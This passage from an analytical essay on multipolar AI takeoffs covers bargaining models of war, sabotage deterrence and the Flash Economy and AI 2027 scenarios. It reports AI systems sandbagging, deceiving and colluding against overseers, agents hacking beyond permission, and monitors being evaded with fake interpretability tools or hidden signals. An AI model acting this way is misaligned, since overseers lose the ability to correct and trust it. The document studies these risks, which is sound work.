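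Similarity between the systems might also help. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A system playing against a near-copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Some decision theorists endorse this reasoning and also apply it to acts of aggression. It could matter in a fast multipolar takeoff if followers had kept up with the leader by copying its model.

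However, the incentives that cause conflicts also encourage people to use AI to win them. Hammond and colleagues give the mild example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. More serious cases include extortion using private information found through AI surveillance, and hacking a rival's AI system to limit what it can do. Military planners already have tools built on language models, and systems that recommend or make decisions in a crisis could escalate it faster than anyone intended.

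Alignment does not prevent conflict between AI systems, because systems that faithfully serve owners with opposing interests will pursue those interests, perhaps more effectively than the owners could. Even systems that settled every human dispute might have disputes among themselves that are harder to settle. Hammond and colleagues compare them to adults who can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

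### When one side is about to become weaker

For takeoffs, the most important commitment problem comes from a shift in power. Suppose the prize is still 1 and fighting still has a cost of 0.1 to each side, but side A's chance of winning will soon fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, side B will have a 0.8 chance of winning and could expect 0.7 from fighting. B won't accept less than that, so A can count on at most 0.3 later and therefore fights now.

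B also gets 0.4 from fighting today, so it would prefer to avoid this war and would gladly promise A half of the prize. But A knows that B can demand a new deal once B is stronger.

In general, suppose A's chance of winning will fall from p to q, and war costs the sides a and b. A gets p − a by fighting now and at most q + b by waiting, so it fights if

p − q > a + b

A fights if the shift in power is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, so with costs of 0.1 each, the shift has to exceed 0.2.

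| A's chance of winning later | Best deal A can count on later | Value to A of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A waits |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | A is indifferent |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | A fights |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | A fights |

This is a simple case of a broader condition that Powell derived. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each side gets what it could secure by force. He also worked out a version where the sides share a continuing income and care a lot about the future. If war destroys a fraction d of that income, bargaining breaks down when the shift exceeds d / (1 − d). A war that destroys 20% becomes worthwhile if the weakening side's chance of winning will drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys only 5%, a drop of just over 5 points is enough, and if it destroys half, no drop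 is large enough. AI that made attacks cheaper and more precise could therefore make war more likely, because smaller shifts could trigger it.

Fearon stresses that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, whether or not it ever attacked Germany.

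The rising side can sometimes prevent the war by giving away part of its new strength. European powers did something like this when one of them took territory and let its rivals make matching gains. An AI developer could give its rival chips or access to its best model.

Powell describes an earlier model of Fearon's in which states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger. The states never fight if each small concession changes their odds of winning a war only slightly, but a sudden jump in those odds can cause a war. By this logic, computing power is safer to transfer than a copy of a model, because it is easy to hand over in small amounts. A copy can't be divided in the same way, so giving one up might suddenly change the balance of power.

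### Whether simultaneous takeoffs remove the shift

If two AI systems start at the same level and improve at the same rate, neither becomes weaker relative to the other, so this motive for war disappears. A close race could therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, even if both systems become extremely powerful.

The balance has to stay constant, though, and most changes in the lead give one side a reason to attack. If the leader is pulling away, the follower has a reason to attack before it falls further behind. Accelerating progress can widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in months stays the same. If the follower is catching up, the leader has the motive instead.

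The lead might also alternate as each developer finishes a new system, so that each side is temporarily strong in turn. Suppose the two sides will divide the prize when the takeoff ends, and each is equally likely to be ahead then. Whoever leads now can expect its chance of winning to fall back to 0.5 on average. With costs of 0.1 each, it should attack if its current chance is above 0.7.

The size of the lead required depends on how fast capability grows. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula for the odds in a conflict can illustrate this if capability is treated like computing power and the formula's exponent is set to 2. A system with twice its rival's capability would then win 80% of the time.

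| Current lead, if capability doubles every month | Leader's capability advantage | Leader's chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.2 times | 59% | Leader waits |
| 2 weeks | 1.4 times | 67% | Leader waits |
| 1 month | 2 times | 80% | Leader attacks |

The leader reaches 70% with a lead of about 19 days. If capability doubled once a year, the leader would need a lead of more than seven months. So small lags that would be harmless at today's pace could become dangerous in a fast takeoff. The exact figures depend on made-up costs and an untested formula, and they don't account for whether the leader has time to finish an attack before its advantage disappears.

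The problem remains even when shifts in power are unpredictable. Powell's simple condition assumes that both sides can foresee the shift, but he notes that his more general version allows for random shifts. A leader that doesn't know when its position will worsen can still judge that it is unusually good now.

### Striking a rival's AI project

The side about to become weaker could be a government watching a foreign AI project. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this case and concludes that advanced AI creates an unusually severe commitment problem. Normally, a country that breaks a treaty loses trade and allies. A country whose superintelligence gave it a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so others would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. The post estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence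 alone would gain this advantage. Other countries might then go to war to stop it, even if they would have been happy to share in the benefits.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list this kind of preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They think it is especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. But they question whether winning the race would allow complete domination.

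That belief makes a big difference. Suppose two equally strong countries would each lose 0.3 in a war today, and one of them is about to develop superintelligence. If the other strikes now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If it waits and its rival gains total dominance, it gets nothing, because a dominant country could win a war with little loss and wouldn't need to concede 0.3 to avoid one. If it waits and the balance of power survives, it can get a deal worth at most 0.8. It should strike only if it puts the chance of total dominance above 75%. If each side would lose just 0.1 in a war, the threshold would be 33%.

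Nuclear weapons make war very destructive, so they should give countries a reason to wait. But a country's nuclear weapons would stop protecting it if a rival's AI learned to disable them, and a government that expected this might feel it had to act early. Chan and colleagues also warn that rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action if an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

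Sabotaging an AI project would usually cost much less than a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a deterrence proposal on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They predict that a state will threaten to disable any foreign AI project that endangers its survival, because the project's owner might use it to monopolise power or might lose control of it. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically destroying data centres. If every major power can do this to every other, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could be stable, but only if states take care to maintain it.

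In the bargaining model, a successful threat of this kind prevents the shift in power. Neither side has to trust the other's promises about what it would do with superintelligence, because neither side gets superintelligence first.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has drawn criticism. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI progress has no clear red line like the one in nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows what counts as an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated trigger and a credible threat to respond, and concludes that the current version doesn't meet the conditions for stability.

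A fast takeoff makes detection harder still. A government has to notice the takeoff, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage before its rival is too strong to stop. If these steps take four, two and three weeks, sabotage comes a week too late to stop an eight-week takeoff. Noticing may take the longest, because developers first use their strongest systems internally. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders seeing it. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does and how fast it is improving. These reports would give at least the developer's own government more warning.

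Rival states could prepare earlier, for example by setting up hidden access to a data centre's systems. They could also act at the first sign of trouble, but that would cause more false alarms. If a government checked ten projects a month, and each check had a 1% chance of falsely indicating a takeoff, it would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

AI systems could trigger such alarms themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Between two hostile countries, such a break-in could easily look like deliberate sabotage.

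The other main objection to MAIM is that sabotage could escalate. The target might retaliate against the attacker's data centres, or against something else, and both countries might have nuclear weapons. Limited sabotage is a less dangerous response to a false alarm than the annihilation in the Flash War. But MAIM has the same basic structure, in which each side responds to threats with threats of its own, and it doesn't guarantee that sabotage will stop after the first attack.

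Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and the useful question is how to make them less dangerous. If their prediction is right, this is a reasonable answer to the escalation objection, because the threats would otherwise go unmanaged. It is a weaker answer to the objection about detection, since a government that wants to stop a takeoff could still find out too late.

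If several takeoffs happened at once, disabling one project would help the others, a problem that doesn't arise in a contest between one leader and one challenger. A state might therefore have to disable all of them at about the same time. If it had a takeoff of its own under way, its rivals would have good reason to see the sabotage as a bid for dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. Agreements would still need some way to hold the stronger side to its word. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests two: reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others. The second would help only if foreign governments could verify the refusal. The post also favours more openness about AI capabilities, but says this could backfire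 if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

### Language models in simulated conflicts

Experiments with language models offer some evidence about how AI systems behave in conflicts, although the systems tested are much weaker than those in these scenarios. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents controlled eight countries. The researchers tried five off-the-shelf models, and all five escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available. Arms races and aggressive strategies emerged quickly, including in runs that began from neutral conditions. Other studies from the same period found that language models often responded more aggressively than people in military simulations and made inconsistent decisions in crises.

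In a second experiment from 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested whether 15 language models could share a resource in three situations: fishing in a lake, grazing animals on common land, and limiting industrial pollution. The agents would all do well if everyone held back, but each could gain in the short run by taking more. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. A collapsed fishery counts as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, even though no one fights a war in these games.

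The escalation study is the closer match to the Flash War, and it suggests that letting models make military decisions could be dangerous even if none of them malfunctions. But the models were playing countries in a text game with nothing at stake, and they may have been imitating novels and war histories, which are full of escalation. Developers have also released far more capable models since 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems would do.

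It is also unclear from the results why the models escalated. More capable systems might do better if the models misjudged one another's strength, but greater intelligence alone might not help if they couldn't rely on one another's promises. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running the same crisis several times and changing one condition at a time, such as whether the agents can see each other's forces, make binding agreements, or expect one country to become much stronger in the next round.

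## The Flash Economy scenario, in which competition without war ends human control

In the Flash Economy, the other fast story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI systems take control of the world mainly by doing business. A fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and wants people to use it. On day 1 it publishes free software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that run a business by themselves. Each DAO searches the web for companies that could profit from working together, introduces them by email and takes a cut.

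| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 30 | Five DAOs are running |
| Day 60 | Dozens are running |
| Day 90 | Many can reliably predict how companies and the stock market will behave, and many do their own AI research |
| Days 90–100 | Some publish true but damaging information on anonymous news sites, which makes companies readier to deal with them |
| Day 150 | DAOs have deals with almost every major company |
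| By month 6 | Work starts on mines, factories and heavily defended facilities |
| Months 6–12 | One DAO builds free homes, reaching 100,000 a day |
| Start of year 2 | A DAO brokers worldwide nuclear disarmament, and lethal drones visit some leaders to encourage them |
| During year 2 | Three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories |

People do very well at first. The housing project hires 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, and pays them generously when robots replace them. Many homeowners get free cars and yachts so that they won't call for regulation. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be helping.

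One of the three factory-building DAOs then starts to outgrow the others. To avoid a war, all three agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own. People eventually realise that the DAOs' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the DAOs' facilities and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and everyone dies.

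### Many systems from one release

All the DAOs descend from a single public release, so the story doesn't depend on several laboratories making the same breakthrough in the same month. Bostrom expected the first project to finish a fast takeoff before the second began, but here anyone can start on day 1. The story depends instead on CoinMart giving away its breakthrough and on the DAOs getting enough computing power to improve on it, which they do by making deals with human companies.

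In the Flash Economy, CoinMart could prevent the disaster by keeping its software private, whereas persuading one of several advanced laboratories to hold back would leave the others racing. Once the software is out, nobody can recall it, and rules aimed at a few large laboratories would miss dozens of small developers. The DAOs might share faults because they share code, though they work in different industries and soon develop their own methods.

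### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch attributes the story's outcome to a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that would end the same way whoever carried out each step. He illustrates this with three versions of a slower story, the Production Web. In each, companies automate over several years, and people lose control and then die. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind.

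He thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, which corrects departures from its course as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Here the loop is competitive pressure. Suppose ten equal companies compete, and one requires a person to approve every major deal. If its output doubles every two months while the others' doubles every month, its share of total output falls from 10% to 1.4% in six months, and automation overall hardly slows.

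Critch therefore suggests that developers give every system a strong preference against displacing people, and that governments and companies reduce the pressure to compete. He thinks both are arguably necessary.

### Whether aligned firms would turn against their owners

Christiano, commenting on the post, didn't see why competition would lead to this outcome if the systems were aligned. An aligned firm would also automate fully and produce as efficiently as it could, but its profits would go to shareholders, who need food and air. He asked Critch to identify the decision in which such a firm acts against its owners. If oxygen ran short, he expected an aligned firm to work as hard to secure it as other firms work to build factories. He also expected its automated chief executive to tell the board what was going wrong.

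Critch answered with an example in which the automated chief executive at first checks its plans with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

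Christiano replied that this chief executive is badly misaligned. A system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while knowing that its actions will kill them is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

They also disagreed about the cost of preserving human values. Christiano estimated that if most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, the second owner's share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is only about 31%, which strengthens his case that the cost is small. Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worried more about the early part of a multipolar takeoff, when systems that pursue only power might get ahead and everyone else might copy them or invest in them to keep up.

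Christiano asked why such systems would get ahead at all. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese rival would lose money, so he saw no reason for the two industries to cooperate better than their governments. Critch replied that automated companies could negotiate faster and more creatively, and so find deals that benefit both sides. This explains why the companies would trade a lot, but not why their owners would lose the proceeds.

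Another commenter argued that governments with honest AI advisers would learn that extinction was coming, and that a few major powers could force a slowdown. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century as competing cultures gave up control of their technology, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

Christiano is right only if aligned systems report bad news and return resources on request, even after their owners have told them to hurry. Protecting people also has to take few resources, and property rights have to hold. Critch's argument depends on human checks slowing companies down enough to lose them business, and on companies and governments failing to agree on limits in time. It also assumes that AI systems will obey orders to hurry rather than negotiate the missing agreement themselves, which some commenters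 expected aligned systems to do. Critch therefore thinks the outcome depends on progress in bargaining and governance, and would rather additional researchers worked on those than on alignment.

As written, the Flash Economy fits Christiano's account better. Its DAOs learn to maximise production and exchange, and they keep doing so after it stops benefiting anyone. The classification of seven takeover scenarios therefore lists it as outer misalignment, and Critch agreed to call objectives of this kind misaligned. His emphasis on the process helps explain why people would build these systems and keep using them. The board example is a better test of whether harm could occur without misalignment, because each chief executive does what its board told it to do.

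### Recent work on competition and human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI ability or any plan to seize power. Economies serve people partly because they depend on human workers and consumers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages, much of their spending power and the ability to strike. Companies that kept strict human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly describes people losing control through a series of sensible business decisions, each of which saves time or money.

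According to Kulveit and colleagues, this can happen even if every AI system follows the goals it has been given, which supports Critch's argument. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. The Flash Economy moves from relative to absolute disempowerment in its second year. Governments could share out the profits, but people would then depend on states that no longer needed their taxes.

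*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also emphasizes human checks, arguing that the effort needed to verify AI's work determines whether people stay actively involved or the economy becomes hollow. The boards in Critch's scenario face this problem when they cancel their meetings.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how people and AI would divide resources. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people, x_h the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI, and x̄ the share that keeps human workers and institutions running. If the AI doesn't care about people, a deal can leave both sides better off only if

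θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

If people need 10% of resources and x̄ is no higher, trade can protect them until the AI could produce 90% of its output alone. Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ.

Once the AI is fully independent, it leaves people as well off as before only if it cares about them enough. The weight α that it places on human welfare must be at least

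κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

where κ is how much the AI can achieve per unit of resources and b_H is human welfare before AI, which is 0.63 in the model's units. If people need 10% of resources, the minimum weight is 14% when κ is 1, 61% when κ is 10, and 94% when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on how the model measures welfare. If technology reduced the share people need as quickly as κ grew, the minimum would stay the same.

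Protecting people could take few resources, as Christiano thinks, but an AI that didn't care about people would still have no reason to protect them. This supports his view that alignment is essential.

Another of Mohseni's results supports Critch's focus on competition. Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share x_a, and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

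σq < x_a

If aligned variants leave people 5%, a 20% chance of losing half its resources is enough to stop a misaligned variant from spreading, but a 5% chance isn't. If the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. With an initial detection rate of 20%, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than half the population. DAOs that used copies of one another as monitors could have this problem.

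Markets may also discourage some misbehaviour. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divide computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. If many agents neglect useful work, companies need fewer employees and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents that value profits a reason to return to it. This effect weakens if the misbehaviour makes a shared disaster more likely, because a disaster reduces profits but not test scores. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible inputs, and the results implied little misbehaviour. This is weak evidence because the inputs were the language models' guesses.

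This discipline would do little to stop the Flash Economy. It encourages AI agents to produce more, which Critch's DAOs already do. The effect on wages also depends on companies still employing people.

### What could happen in months

The first five months of the story mostly involve software, contracts and news, which could change very quickly, but the second year involves far more physical construction. Each factory-building factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none shut down, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week.

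Real factories take much longer to build. Denain and Rivière (2026) find in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a new one takes at least 6 to 9 months in China and usually two years or more in the West, although Western companies can convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Current supplies of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that humans manage production, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

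*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes machines that build machines in its growth estimate. Binder uses 2017 US data on what 402 industries buy from one another, and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with existing methods. Critch's factories would double in about nine hours, more than 900 times as fast. During the transition to full automation, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation about four.

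New technology could shorten these times. Binder assumes no new inventions but expects AI to transform production within a few doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. AI could design them and manage the workers.

| Part of the story | What it requires | Plausible speed |
|---|---|---|
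| DAOs multiply and improve | Software and rented computing power | Months |
| Companies hand over decisions | Contracts, and managers willing to sign them | Months, if competition is intense |
| AI replaces human workers in mines, factories and power plants | Millions of robots and new supply chains | Years with current methods |
| Industry uses up land, water and oxygen | An economy many times larger than today's | Years, unless new technology makes construction much faster |

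People could therefore lose practical control of the economy years before AI systems could manage without them. During those years, the systems would still need human miners, electricians and builders. These workers could refuse to work, but they would have to act together. Mohseni finds that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than if it had made no deal.

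Slow construction also gives governments more time to respond, but governments compete too. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months. After ten years, a rival that started at the same size and doubled every year would be 16 times as large. A country that reinvested 95%, as in Christiano's example, would stay much closer to its rival, but one that banned automation would fall much further behind. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead.

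## The AI 2027 scenario, in which rival superintelligences make a deal

In the Flash Economy, three automated businesses avoid a war by dividing the Earth into sectors. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar bargain in far more detail, between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario as a forecast, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It has two endings, one in which almost everyone dies and another in which most people live well.

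In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. A vaguer forecast would be more likely to come true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are worth having even when each one is unlikely.

### A two-month gap

The leading American developer is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, and by August the gap is two months. DeepCent still has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%.

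OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research on algorithms tenfold in June and 25-fold in August, so the two-month gap equals between 20 and 50 months of research at the pace people would manage without AI.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. For example, adding random noise to copies of the model improves their performance on some safety research, as if they had been holding back on purpose. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. Other staff reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending.

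The main argument for continuing is that OpenBrain's lead is so short that China could overtake it during a pause. The United States could prevent this by attacking Chinese data centres or negotiating a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme, yet China has already asked for an arms control treaty, without success. In November of the race ending, when DeepCent is three months behind, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning.

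### Two endings, two deals

In the race ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. In 2028 each system persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries give their AI systems more control. A year later the two systems propose peace.

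In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off communication between copies of Agent-4, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It then trains more transparent systems, but loses its lead by doing so. By December 2027 the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable. To regain the lead, the President makes five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. China considers going to war in response. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that doesn't work. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, OpenBrain's superintelligence, and offers to betray China.

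| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4, which is aligned with its American overseers, and DeepCent-2, which is misaligned |
| Terms | They work together against people, then create one successor that serves both | Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and a free hand on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest of space |
| What governments know | Both believe the successor will serve their people | The White House knows everything, but Beijing knows only about a public peace treaty |
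| Enforcement | Both countries replace their systems with the successor, Consensus-1 | The same, using chips that can run only Consensus-1 |
| What happens to people | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 | People become rich, and a bloodless coup in 2030 removes China's government |

In the slowdown ending, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the American systems, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether its members give up that power or keep it permanently.

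The killing in the race ending depends on both systems being misaligned. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to Beijing in the slowdown ending, the two systems could still have made a deal, but China's government would have been a party to it. Everyone else would have depended on what the two governments chose to ask for.

### How the systems bind each other

Rivals often fail to avoid wars that would leave both worse off, mainly because neither can trust the other's promises. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other either, but they reach a deal because they have different goals and can build something that enforces it.

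DeepCent-2 wants computing power and interesting research tasks and cares very little about Earth, while Safer-4's overseers care a lot about it. Each side can therefore give up something it hardly values. DeepCent-2 will even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra percent of the resources in space. Two systems that each wanted to cover the Earth with its own factories would have less to trade.

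To enforce the deal, the systems jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold the terms regardless of later orders or retraining. Each country then replaces its old chips in stages with ones that run Consensus-1, while inspectors watch, so that both finish at about the same time. If a side breaks the deal when 30% of its machines run Consensus-1, it has to fight those machines as well as the other side. It could hide some data centres, but the machines running Consensus-1 would look for them.

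A simple calculation shows how this protection depends on the balance of power. Suppose the leader is R times as strong as the follower, strength is proportional to the number of chips, and both sides have replaced a fraction f of theirs. A leader that breaks the deal fights with R(1 − f) against 1 + Rf, so it is still the stronger side as long as

f < (R − 1) / 2R

| Leader's strength compared with the follower's | Share replaced before the leader would be outmatched |
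|---|---|
| Equal | None |
| 1.5 times | 17% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 5 times | 40% |
| 10 times | 45% |

If the rivals have equal computing power, both are safe once the first chip is replaced. A leader with OpenBrain's fivefold advantage could back out until 40% of the chips had been replaced, and until then the follower would have to hope that the leader preferred the deal to a destructive war. Once half the chips have been replaced, any leader would lose by breaking the deal. Replacing the most important chips first, as *AI 2027* suggests, would make the deal safe sooner.

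The design of Consensus-1 is a weaker point, because both systems have to be sure that it will do what they agreed. *AI 2027* accepts that nobody could build such a system today, but expects this to be easy once researchers know how to align superintelligence. However, a much more capable system might hide a flaw that its partner can't find. In the race ending, Agent-5 fools its overseers with a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts, which gives correct results in every test and then wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The same trick might work on DeepCent-2, which was only mildly superhuman at the start of 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond human genius by the middle of that year.

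In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the deal between these two systems implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiation would be difficult. He also thinks Agent-4 might refuse to build a successor unless it was sure the successor would share its values. If he's right, the same worry would make both systems reluctant to hand everything to Consensus-1.

People can't protect themselves in the same way. They don't understand the successor's design well enough to check it, and by then AI systems are running both the negotiations and the security of the data centres. Lie detectors for diplomats wouldn't help much either, because China would distrust any built by American AI, and Chinese AI could sabotage the ones China built.

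### A three-way deal with a smaller share for people

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario begins with three American companies a month apart. It includes two such deals, which last for different reasons. In October 2027, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and DeepCent's model, Deep-1, decides to cooperate with the copy. They merge, mixing hundreds of thousands of copies of both models throughout DeepCent's operations. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but the partnership lasts because neither ever can.

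The second deal includes Elara-3, an aligned American system that is about to pull ahead. By December, Agent-4 is running in more than a dozen countries and has helped terrorist groups start making biological weapons. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, now called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. The deal still gives them a combined 75% of space, with the other 25% going to Elara-3 and the people it represents.

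They get so much because Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and doesn't like to gamble. If it had a 90% chance of winning everything, accepting 25% would make sense only if it valued avoiding the war at least as much as 65% of all the resources in space. A system that cares about people is easier to threaten than one that doesn't, so being aligned could be a handicap in bargaining.

This deal is also much harder to enforce at first, because the new chips take almost a year to make. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips and search for hidden data centres. The treaty could collapse at any time during those months, and the author finds it hard to say whether it would.

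The 2026 scenario took the idea of a jointly built successor from *AI 2027*, so their similar endings are weak evidence that real systems would converge on one. Its author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected many countries' interests. He ran into problems with both, but he isn't sure whether they reflect how the world works or the limits of his imagination.

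### Whether rival systems would fight first

Carlsmith's 2022 test for catastrophe is whether nearly all people permanently lose power, which can happen without a single winner. The race ending meets this test while there are still two superintelligences. People probably have their last realistic chance of keeping control in December 2027. The merger, which removes the risk of a war between the systems, comes more than a year later.

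The "AGI battle royale" argument is more hopeful. On this view, a misaligned system with rivals can't wait until it is sure of winning, because another system might win first. It has to attack early, while it is still likely to fail. The fighting would be hard to miss, so people would have a warning, and a losing system might offer to help them against the others.

The 2026 scenario partly supports this. Agent-4 and Deep-2 push the world towards war despite having only a 10% chance of success, because they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. An Iranian drone swarm strikes a major American-run data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and people can see that something is badly wrong. But the misaligned systems also find human allies, as more than a dozen governments choose to run Agent-4 because they fear it less than American dominance.

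A warning that an AI is misaligned also works only if people believe it. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats correctly tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse to share the model. They agree to run tests themselves, but DeepCent-2 controls the security of the data centres they use, and it passes. In the 2026 scenario, the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has deleted the worst evidence and accuses Elara-3 in return. Human experts find the results ambiguous, although the President still shuts Agent-4 down.

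Whether the systems fight or bargain probably depends on how close they are in capability and how much they know about each other.

| | They know each other's strength and goals | They know little about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Close in capability | A deal is likely, and people may never hear of it | A war by misjudgement is more likely, and people would probably notice |
| Far apart | The leader can dictate terms or win quickly | The follower may hide, or ask people for help |

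The battle royale argument is strongest when systems are close in capability but know little about each other. Those conditions could well hold early in a fast multipolar takeoff, when companies keep their best models secret, but they might not last. Each side can learn a lot about the other from stolen models and spies, and systems that resemble each other can guess the rest, as DeepCent-2 does. DeepCent-2 might make its offer secretly, by planting hints in its public writing that only Safer-4 would understand. If people could block such channels, a private deal would be harder to reach, but the systems might also be more likely to fight.

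### Two powers that become one

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the takeoff from the first superhuman AI researcher to a system far better than the best people at every mental task takes four months. The authors think the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

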